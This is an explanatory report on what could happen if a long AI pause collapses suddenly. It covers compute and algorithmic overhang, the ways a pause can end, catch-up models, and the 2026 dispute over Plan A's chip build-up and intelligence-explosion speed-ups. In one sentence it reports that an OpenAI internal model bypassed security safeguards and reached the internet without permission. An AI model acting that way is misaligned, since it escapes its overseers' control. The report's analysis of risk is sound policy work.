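# If a long AI pause collapses suddenly: the catch-up surge and what could offset it

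## What an AI pause stops, what keeps growing, and how a pause can end

An AI pause is an enforced halt or cap on developing more capable artificial intelligence. It might be a treaty, a national law or a regulator's order, and it might last six months or thirty years. People who propose one mainly want to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems, and governments time to build bodies able to oversee them.

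A common objection to an AI pause is that if it ends suddenly, AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused. During the pause, chips may keep improving, researchers may keep finding better ways to train AI, and investors may keep money ready. Developers could then use all of this at once.

During a pause, a gap builds up between the AI that exists and the AI that developers could quickly build if the restrictions vanished. This gap is usually called overhang. Compute overhang is the part that comes from having more or better chips than the rules have let developers use. Algorithmic overhang is the part that comes from training methods that researchers have discovered but not yet applied at full scale. A pause collapses when it ends abruptly and without a plan, because someone defects from it, a government repeals it, its term runs out or the authorities can no longer enforce it.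 A catch-up surge is a period after a collapse when capabilities rise faster than they would have without the pause.

### The inputs to AI progress

Developers train a system such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, by using chips to process a large amount of text and other data and adjust the system's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The standard measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

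How good an AI model is depends on chips, algorithms (the methods of training), spending, skilled people and data, and a pause affects these unevenly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 arguments about pausing, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that a six-month pause would not slow hardware progress and would slow algorithms only slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models on which to try new ideas. That seems right for six months but is less clear over ten years, because chip makers invest when they expect customers, and a developer that is not allowed to train larger models has less reason to order more chips (though it still needs chips to run the models it has).

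Published algorithms remain usable after a long pause. But some work, or become the best choice, only in very large training runs, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Nobody can fully test such methods while a cap is in place. Skilled people are probably the hardest resource to preserve, because researchers who cannot work on better models may leave for other jobs.

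### Three kinds of pause

"Pause" covers policies that affect these inputs in different ways. No government has yet applied any of the three policies below to advanced AI, so we have to infer their effects from the rules.

The most discussed version of a pause is a cap on the largest training runs. Governments set a ceiling, such as the compute used to train GPT-4, and nobody may train above it. They enforce it at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them to countries that don't join. Smaller models remain legal, and so do new uses of old ones. AI therefore keeps improving under a cap, since each better algorithm gets more out of a run of the permitted size. Meanwhile, the stock of chips can grow far beyond what any single permitted run needs. AI Impacts treats this as the central case of a policy that might create an overhang.

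People disagree about whether a cap would speed up work on algorithms, and neither side has much evidence. Stein-Perlman doubts it, because companies would already have good reason to pursue any large efficiency gains within reach, and a shortage of staff or money does not seem to be stopping them. The counterargument is that researchers who know they will get no more compute look for different improvements from researchers who expect twice as much next year. Some of those improvements might also work in bigger runs, in which case the cap would leave more algorithmic overhang.

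Chips also run trained models, and a cap on training does not limit that use. A reader of the AI Impacts essay guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run. If so, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies at once. Larger models raise that number, because a model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

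A ban on capabilities research forbids anyone from looking for ways to make AI more capable, whatever the size of the experiment. It directly targets algorithmic progress and would also disperse the specialists. It doesn't directly limit chips, so a long ban could end with plenty of computing power and rather old methods for using it. It is also hard to police, since a small team testing an idea is much less conspicuous than a data centre.

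A limit on chips restricts how many AI chips companies may make, buy or own. AI Impacts holds that policies which make compute more expensive create no overhang, because a developer freed from the rule still has to get the chips. That reasoning applies to chips that were never made, but not to chips sealed in a warehouse, which their owners could switch on within days of a collapse. Algorithms also keep improving under a chip limit, so the hardware needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. In Alexander's extreme case, a government bans every computer bigger than a laptop, but decades later algorithms may have improved so much that a laptop is enough.

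| Input | Cap on the largest training runs | Ban on capabilities research | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Keep growing | Keep growing, perhaps more slowly as demand weakens | Grow slowly or not at all |
| Algorithms | Keep growing, except methods that need very large runs | Nearly stop, apart from secret work | Keep growing |
| Spending | Continues, with more going to products | Falls if investors expect no better models | Continues, with less going to hardware |
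| Skilled people | Mostly stay | Move to other work | Mostly stay |
| Data | Keep growing | Keep growing | Keep growing |

### Two conditions for a surge

An overhang does no harm while nobody can use it. Stein-Perlman says a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if two conditions are met. The policy must end suddenly or developers must find a way round it, and progress must be able to get most of the way back to where it would have been. A lasting cap that nobody can evade may therefore produce no surge, even with an enormous overhang. There is also no surge if the cap ends overnight but developers can only pick up where they left off.

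How far they can catch up is the harder condition to judge, and AI Impacts models it in two deliberately crude ways. If the largest training run would grow by *g* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year without a pause, and a pause holds its size constant for *T* years, then at the end of the pause it is *g* × *T* orders of magnitude smaller than it would have been.

In the resumption model, growth restarts at the old rate from the old level. Everything arrives *T* years late, and progress is never faster than it would have been without the pause. In the catch-up model, an underlying trend line depends on the general state of technology, and developers jump back to that line as soon as they are allowed to. The jump equals the whole gap, *g* × *T*, or *f* × *g* × *T* if they recover only a fraction *f* of it.

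If the growth rate is half an order of magnitude a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a four-year pause leaves a gap of two orders of magnitude. With full catch-up, the next training run is 100 times larger than the last one before the pause. With *f* at one half it is 10 times larger, and with *f* at zero it is no larger. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two models but does not claim to know where. Even if *f* were known for compute, a run 100 times larger might not yield an AI model as good as the one that much compute would have produced after years of practice.

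Imagine that a company in 2018 had had the chips and money for a training run the size of GPT-4's. If the resulting model would have been only a little weaker than GPT-4, then compute accounts for most of the progress, and developers coming out of a pause could leap ahead. If it would have been far weaker, then the methods and experience gained in the years between were essential. Similarly, a team would do better at a run of 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times GPT-4's, if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before, and a cap prevents that practice. Progress in AI also drives further progress through revenue, investment and AI research tools, which is another reason Stein-Perlman thinks full catch-up is unrealistic.

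Whether a leading company can recover the lead it loses by pausing alone also depends on the model. Under resumption, it permanently loses a month of lead for every month it waits, but it can regain most of that lead under catch-up.

### How a pause can end

Whether a pause ends suddenly depends more on politics and law than on technology. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling on training could disappear, which differ in how much warning they give. It considers a sudden disappearance plausible but far from inevitable.

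- The policy expires on a fixed date and the government does not renew it. Legally this is as abrupt as can be, with a ceiling one day and none the next. But everyone has seen the date coming, so regulators can prepare a successor, and developers can have a large training run ready to start.
- Events meet a condition that the policy's authors wrote into it, such as the opening of a new regulator. This is the easiest ending to plan for. It is still abrupt if the whole restriction lapses at once.
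- A government repeals the policy because opinion has shifted about AI's risks or benefits, or about the policy itself. Legislation usually takes months, which gives some notice, and lawmakers can phase the rules out if they want to.
- A court finds the policy illegal. This is abrupt, and the people running the pause do not choose the moment. Unless the judges delay the effect of their ruling, nothing may be ready to take the policy's place.
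- Alarm about a rival leads a government to drop its own restrictions. The model is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which shocked the United States into a space race. This ending is abrupt, and it also removes the wish for a gradual exit, since the point of dropping the rules is to go fast.
- A company or country defects. If it does so openly, the others may follow within days. If it does so in secret, only the defector speeds up at first, and the general collapse comes when somebody finds out.

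One of these routes can lead to another. A pause in one country is especially vulnerable, because its companies may try to move abroad while foreign ones catch up, and either development can cause enough alarm to end the policy. Enforcement can also weaken slowly. Inspectors can find a training run of 10²⁶ operations far more easily than one of 10²⁰, and as chips get cheaper, more people can afford a run of any given size. This weakening releases the overhang gradually, unless a government notices it and abandons the pause altogether.

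### From the 2023 debate to December 2026

The worry about overhang became a standard objection to pausing in 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month version, partly because of compute overhang and partly because careful developers would lose ground to less careful ones. Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, extended the overhang objection to long pauses, arguing that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release its overhang or need ever harsher international pressure to continue.

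As of December 2026 no general pause is in force, but the mood in the industry has changed a good deal. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, though commercial competition and President Trump's resistance are among the obstacles (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Most of them want less than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a slower pace but still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

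Individual companies have held back their own training. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Delays this short leave hardly any overhang. Even if the catch-up model were exactly right, a company that waits six weeks would have only about six weeks of ordinary progress to make up. Losing ground to competitors is a more serious problem, since by Amodei's estimate the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

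Governments are talking, but they have not yet agreed on any limit to training. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The United States and China have planned a dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field. It is to cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent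 says*, 2026).

Some researchers think this falls well short of what is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown such as the group's Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

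## The case that a sudden end to a long pause is worse than steady progress

People who make this case seldom set it out in full, but it comes down to five claims.

1. While a pause is in force, at least some of the inputs to AI (chips, methods, money) keep growing.
2. The pause will not last for ever.
3. The overhang grows with every year of the pause.
4. When the pause ends, developers use up much of the overhang quickly, so capabilities jump.
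5. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

If all five are true, the pause makes the eventual arrival of powerful AI more dangerous. But the pause also gives people time, so it does harm overall only if the added danger from the jump outweighs what they achieve with that time. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who raise overhang often leave unclear whether they think a pause does harm or just does less good than it seems to.

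### Why a long pause is hard to end

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued against an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of such restrictions between 10% and 50%. He was much less sure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

Barnett expected that if a pause ended, capabilities might jump almost overnight as developers put all their accumulated computing power into training, and that a longer pause would mean a bigger jump. Because everyone could foresee the jump, a government would have a stronger reason to keep the pause each time it considered lifting it, so it might keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly.

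The pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a treaty raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, Barnett estimated that a decade of ordinary progress might undo the increase. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation that training requires. Barnett suggested, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and it cost about $1 million in 2023. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich. Barnett tentatively concluded that only something like a global police state could maintain the pause for more than a few decades.

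So a long pause becomes more dangerous to end and harder to keep. Fear of the jump can help if it leads a government to lift the rules very slowly, which is what someone worried about overhang would want. But it does harm if it keeps the pause in place until enforcement fails and the pause collapses, even though a government could have ended it in an orderly way years earlier.

### What a jump does to testing and correction

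Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, argues that alignment (getting an AI to do what people intend) improves in the same way as any complicated system that engineers build. Engineers rarely get such a system right the first time, so they watch what it does, change it and watch again. She says AI researchers have an advantage over parents and animal trainers because they can read and alter every number inside a neural network.

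Belrose thinks a pause damages this loop in two ways. During the pause, researchers can test their ideas only on models that the rules allow. In 2023 that meant GPT-4 or weaker, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also has a low opinion of the alignment research that people did before they had capable models to study. When the pause ends, models improve too fast for the loop to keep up. With steady progress, each system is only modestly more capable than the last, and researchers can use older, tested systems to help them check the new one. After a jump, they have tested nothing close to the new system, and they may be unable to correct a system much more capable than they are.

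Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden progress of this kind. She treats suddenness as a matter of degree, so even a moderately abrupt jump adds risk. She also expects progress to be gradual if nobody interferes, because each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power. She therefore thinks a pause would introduce a danger that was mostly absent before.

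How much risk a sudden jump adds depends on how safe steady progress would be. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research group Forethought, argues that if rapid AI progress already has a 99% chance of causing human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can add little risk, but if the chance is 10%, it could add much more. Belrose is optimistic about alignment, so a jump could raise her estimate of the risk more than a pessimist's. A pessimist may also doubt that lessons from weaker models apply to dangerous ones, in which case missing the chance to learn them does little harm.

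### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He sees value in a brief pause at a late stage, but he also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. One is overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and AI advances explosively when it ends. That would be riskier than a steadier pace, and the world would have missed its chance to live with weaker AI and adapt to it.

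Several of the other items would make a collapse more likely. The parties to an agreement may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. A pause may cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over resources. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

Some effects of a long pause would make the world more dangerous after it collapses. Development may have moved underground, to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states, or into the military if the pause exempts national security. The push for a pause may have convinced governments that AI is worth competing over. Governments may also have built strong systems of control to enforce the pause.

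Bostrom's other risks have less to do with how a pause ends. Regulators may add paperwork without reducing the real risks. People may spend longer exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. If nobody heeds the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one lose credibility. Some campaigners may turn violent, AI companies may unite against safety researchers, or a temporary halt may become a permanent ban. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the risks on his list, and they can't all happen, since a permanent ban that holds never releases its overhang.

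### Why the speed itself would matter

The capabilities that matter most here, which this report calls the danger range, run from the first AI that could cause a catastrophe up to superintelligence. Nobody knows how wide this range is, but suppose crossing it takes a hundredfold increase in training compute. At the recent growth rate of about five times a year, developers would need a little under three years to cross it, and they would probably train several generations of models on the way. Each generation could reveal problems before the next one arrived. If developers instead paused at the bottom of the range for three years and then caught up completely, their first new run could use 125 times as much compute as the last and take them across the range in a single step.

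That result depends on where the pause began. If the best models were still well short of the danger range, part of the jump would be harmless. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that a sudden rise from zero to ten on a capability scale is worse than a steady climb only if the danger lies near ten and developers gain all ten points at once.

Governments and the public would also have less time. A legislature can easily take a year to pass a law, and a new regulator needs longer to hire people who understand the subject. With gradual progress, a minor accident involving a weak system can lead to rules that prevent a serious accident later. After a jump, officials would have to write rules for systems that hardly anyone had used.

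More developers could take part in the catch-up surge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that as hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build superintelligence, including some that have no money for a safety team and are too small for inspectors to notice. At current rates of improvement, a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much chip performance after three years. After a three-year pause, a training run ten times the size of the cap would therefore cost only about three times what a run at the cap cost when the pause began. One reader of the LessWrong essay added that a cap gives newcomers time to learn what the leading companies already know.

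A sudden end to a long pause also makes a race more likely. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a developer that is ahead to use its lead to take extra precautions. But after years under a cap, the leading developer may not be far ahead. Everyone can start on the same day, and everyone knows that the others have chips and methods ready to use. Forethought points out that a developer who fears a rival is about to use its stock has a reason to go first, and that this fear can end a pause that might otherwise have held.

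Forethought is especially worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Chips stockpiled during a pause would make an explosion faster. They could also make one possible when a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented it.

### A three-year pause in numbers

A reader of the LessWrong essay estimated how much potential growth in training runs would build up during a three-year cap on the largest ones. In the reader's scenario, Nvidia releases three new generations of gaming chips during the cap, each four times better than the last, so the same money buys 64 times as much computing power. The reader wrote that algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware, so they should contribute at least another factor of 64. The reader also assumed that the amount developers are willing to spend on a single run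 doubles each year, which gives a factor of 8. The combined factor is about 32,000.

The figure for chips is far too high. Nvidia releases a new gaming generation roughly every two years, not every year. The fourfold improvement is for running a finished model, not training one, and it compares one chip with another, whereas the calculation needs performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which is a factor of about 3.3 over three years.

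The figure for spending is too low by recent standards, since the cost of the largest runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold over three years. Budgets for large runs might not keep growing while such runs were illegal, but companies also buy computing power to serve their customers, and a cap wouldn't stop those purchases. Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

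The reader's guess that algorithms improve by a factor of 4 each year looks reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, but the result ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on the data and method. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

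| Factor | Reader's estimate, per year | Over three years | Recent rates, per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 4 | 64 | 1.49 | 3.3 |
| Spending on the largest run | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 43 |
| Chips and spending together | 8 | 512 | 5.2 | about 140 |
| Algorithms | 4 | 64 | 6 | 216 |
| Everything together | 32 | about 32,000 | 31 | about 31,000 |

The total has hardly changed, but only by coincidence. With Ho's interval for algorithms, the total could be anywhere from about 1,100 to about 18 million.

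More importantly, the jump would be far smaller than a factor of 32,000. The reader assumed only a cap on large runs, so developers can use better algorithms as they appear. By the third year, the best legal models already have most of the benefit, and people have had time to get used to them. A collapse would then mainly release computing power, by a factor of 512 on the reader's figures and about 140 on the newer ones. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute, five times a year, gives 125. Any of these would still be a big step, since by the reader's own comparison a factor of 64 already exceeds the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

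A pause could release the full 32,000 at once only if it let researchers find new methods and companies accumulate chips and money, while forbidding everyone from using them to build better AI.

Even a 125-fold increase in compute may be too high an estimate for the first training run after a collapse. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity for AI grew 2.6 times in a year, which would multiply it by about 18 over three years. A developer could then train with about 18 times as much compute by using the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time. To reach 125 times, it would need seven times that share, or a much longer run, and it might have to take chips away from paying customers. A developer with only its old budget would get the 3.3-fold increase that comes from better chips. The LessWrong essayist also replied that chip makers and AI companies would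 invest less during a pause, which would lower all these figures.

Without a pause, the same three years would have brought the same 125-fold growth, at a rate of about fivefold a year. If catch-up is complete, the pause has changed only the timing, so the argument depends on the danger of rapid progress.

Chips improve much more over a longer pause. Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, and calculated that it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. At Epoch AI's more recent rate, the figures would be about 54 and 2,900.

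### Methods found during the pause

Algorithmic overhang needs separate treatment because some methods show their full value only in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. In runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times less. By extrapolation, the switch to an early transformer would alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the study takes as a 2023 training budget.

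Researchers who found a comparable method under a cap would see only part of its benefit. If its advantage grew with scale at the same rate, a run 125 times larger than the cap would multiply that advantage by another seven or eight, on top of the gain from the extra computing power. This estimate is rough at best, since the experiments used tiny models and the trend may not hold for large ones.

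A cap would also keep developers from discovering some methods at all. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. So a pause might leave fewer finished methods than current rates suggest, along with untested ideas that developers could try as soon as the pause collapsed.

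The stock may also be smaller than current rates imply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast compute requirements fall for matching an existing level of capability. Developers can often match a strong model with little compute by training a smaller one on its outputs, but under a cap they would have no stronger model to learn from.

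A single new method that needs far less computing power than today's would be more worrying. Suppose the first catastrophic AI would take 10²⁸ operations to train with current methods, and during the pause somebody finds a way to train it with a thousandth of that. It would then take 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. Developers could train it on the chips they had before the pause, without building any new data centres. A limit on chip production would not help, and even a cap on training compute set at GPT-4's level would permit the run.

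It is hard to know how likely such a find is. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gains that the 2025 study measured, so very large single steps happen but seem to be rare. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements in algorithms made training only 7.5 times more efficient while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. It also finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. One company might therefore come out of a pause with a private method that gives it a large advantage.

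Training methods are also easier to hide and copy than chips, since one may fit in an email. Forethought describes a version of this problem under Plan A, where researchers would publish new methods and an international body would forbid those it judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods almost at once.

### Superintelligence on a home computer

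In Bostrom's most extreme case, a pause lasts so long that dangerous models, or even superintelligence, can run on consumer hardware. Governments can monitor a few hundred large data centres, but not every gaming computer in the world. The 2022 paper on AI timelines has the same worst case, in which anyone can create a superintelligence with one personal computer.

Ordinary computers can already run models that are not far behind the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

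Running a model is much easier than training one. If a pause stops everyone from training a dangerous model, there is none to download, however good home computers become. After a collapse, though, a well-equipped developer could train one and then publish it or have it stolen. If that happened today, only organisations with a lot of hardware could run a copy at first, but after a long enough pause, home computers would be good enough for anyone to run it the same day.

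Training at home would take longer to become possible. At Epoch AI's rate for chips, Barnett's $1 million run of 10²⁴ operations would cost $2,500 about fifteen years after 2023. That run would produce a human-level AI only if researchers had found methods about as efficient as the human brain, and nobody knows whether they would. A three-year pause would be far too short for this to happen, but a twenty-year pause might be long enough. If it were, a careful plan for lifting the rules would be of little use, because governments would already have lost the ability to enforce them.

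## The 2026 dispute over building up computing power during a slowdown

Most of the 2023 debate was about pauses that nobody had described in detail. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much more specific proposal, Plan A, with a timetable and a growth rate for computing power. Critics could use these to calculate how much faster AI might advance if the plan collapsed after three years or ten.

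The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the US government does what the group recommends. The group proposes the plan but doesn't expect it to happen. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors put its chances between 3% and 15%, and complains that the story assumes the political change the plan would need.

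### What Plan A would do

In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to go more slowly. Neither trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other is complying. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and make. They also trace existing chips, most of which are in data centres too big to hide, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that the other side's inspectors can visit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

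Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, told Lawfare in August that there would be two sorts of data centre. Some would run AI models for customers, whose conversations would stay private. Engineers would limit the connections between chips at these sites, making the sites very inefficient for training. Companies would do their research and training at the other sites and would have to publish what they did there.

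From about 2030 the two governments hold back software progress, mainly to prevent an intelligence explosion. Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Computing power keeps growing and accounts for most of the improvement in AI. The governments raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, once AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and researchers use those AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, though the governments could wait longer if nobody had solved alignment by then.

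Under Plan A, companies would keep their chips in use by serving customers and training the models that the rules permit, whereas a cap on training runs might leave some chips idle. But companies under Plan A could not use their chips to automate AI research at full speed, which is probably the first thing they would do after a collapse.

### Why the authors would keep adding chips

Kokotajlo gave his reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July. One is that governments can reverse hardware progress by destroying data centres, whereas nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more of the misalignment risk than bigger versions of familiar kinds. A new design may break the methods developers use to align and monitor models, while a larger model of the same type is only slightly riskier.

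More computing power also makes it easier for developers to choose safer methods. Today's models reason in text that people can read, known as a chain of thought. Future models might reason more efficiently in numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. A developer that expects to have ten times as many chips in a year or two can stay with readable text even if it takes ten times as much computing power, whereas one with a fixed stock of chips would have to work at a tenth of the speed.

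In Astral Codex Ten's account, the main reason to stop at 2040, even if more time makes superintelligence safer, is that deals break down, as several arms agreements have. Friedman reports the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, or about 18% over the first three years.

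The paper gives other reasons not to wait for decades. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to reach superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until people could train dangerous AI on hardware that a university can afford, and then neither side could verify a deal. The world would also still face dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, which better AI might help prevent.

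The paper puts the chance of serious trouble within a decade at about even, yet under its plan the world would keep building chips until the trouble came.

### The 25-fold and 600-fold figures

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised this problem when he read a draft of the plan, and then wrote the essay on "dry tinder". He compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to help people study it. If the fire gets through after all, it burns the city down much faster. (He admits that the analogy is flawed, partly because the city has to let the fire in eventually.)

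His calculation uses two numbers. The first is the growth rate of the world's stock of chips. Forethought takes this from a supplement to Plan A, in which computing power grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 make 2.1 orders of magnitude, so computing power grows slightly more than 100-fold by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2, the midpoint of the later range, add 1.9, or slightly less than another 100-fold. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

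Davidson also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases therefore make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four make it 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

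The second number is much less certain than the first, and the plan's team has given different values for it. The day after Plan A came out, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimated that having ten times less computing power would slow research sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. On Lawfare a month later, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times more would make research about three times faster. These differences compound with every tenfold increase in computing power, so they matter far more in 2040 than in 2033.

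| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips | Breakdown in 2033 | A year's explosion then takes | Breakdown in 2040 | A year's explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Kokotajlo's guess) | 9 times faster | 6 weeks | 81 times faster | 4 or 5 days |
| 3.5 (low end of the interval) | 12 times faster | 1 month | 150 times faster | 2 or 3 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 25 times faster | 2 weeks | 625 times faster | 14 hours |
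| 6 (the project's best guess) | 36 times faster | 10 days | about 1,300 times faster | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end of the interval) | 64 times faster | 6 days | about 4,100 times faster | 2 hours |

The 2040 column should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates to 10,000 times more chips from a published interval that describes what happens when researchers have ten times fewer. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that research needs more than computing power, and that some steps take time however many chips there are. For example, more chips may let researchers run more week-long experiments at once, but each experiment will still take a week.

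If 5% of the original year, about 18 days, is waiting that more chips can't shorten, the 25-fold speed-up falls to about 11-fold and the 600-fold one to about 19-fold. An explosion would then take a month after a breakdown in 2033 and nearly three weeks after one in 2040. That is still alarmingly fast, but the extra seven years of chip building make much less difference than Davidson's figures suggest.

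The growth rate for chips may also be too high. It is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, while Epoch AI's recent figure for AI computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year, or about 18-fold over three years. At Epoch's rate, an explosion would be about seven times faster on Davidson's assumption, rather than 25 times. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will slow further, from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, because the machines that make advanced chips are in short supply. It measures data centres by the power they draw, so it leaves out gains from more efficient chips. But the economy in Plan A is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, with AIs and robots doing much of the work, so past growth rates for chip production may be a poor guide.

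The two sides agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about its size. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if companies were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month away in 2033. If a deal broke down then, he said, they would rush through a year's work in a month. That is a 12-fold speed-up, about half of Davidson's figure.

These figures exclude gains from the forbidden algorithms, which developers could also start using after a breakdown. Those gains would depend on how many of these algorithms researchers had found and how well the consortium had kept them out of use.

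A reader in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks that governments could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two through regulation. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a new training method, and its national regulator approves it as a way to make AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. The small American agency that should investigate is busy with complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time the agency acts, European and American companies have copied the method. In the same discussion, a commenter reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because publication alone wouldn't discourage companies enough.

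If regulators did fail like this, developers would have fewer unused methods to apply if the deal then broke down. But AI would already have advanced further than the deal was meant to allow, and the world would also have all the extra chips.

### Why the build-up makes a breakdown more likely

Fear that a rival will abandon a pause first can itself end the pause, and under Plan A that fear would grow as the stock of chips grew.

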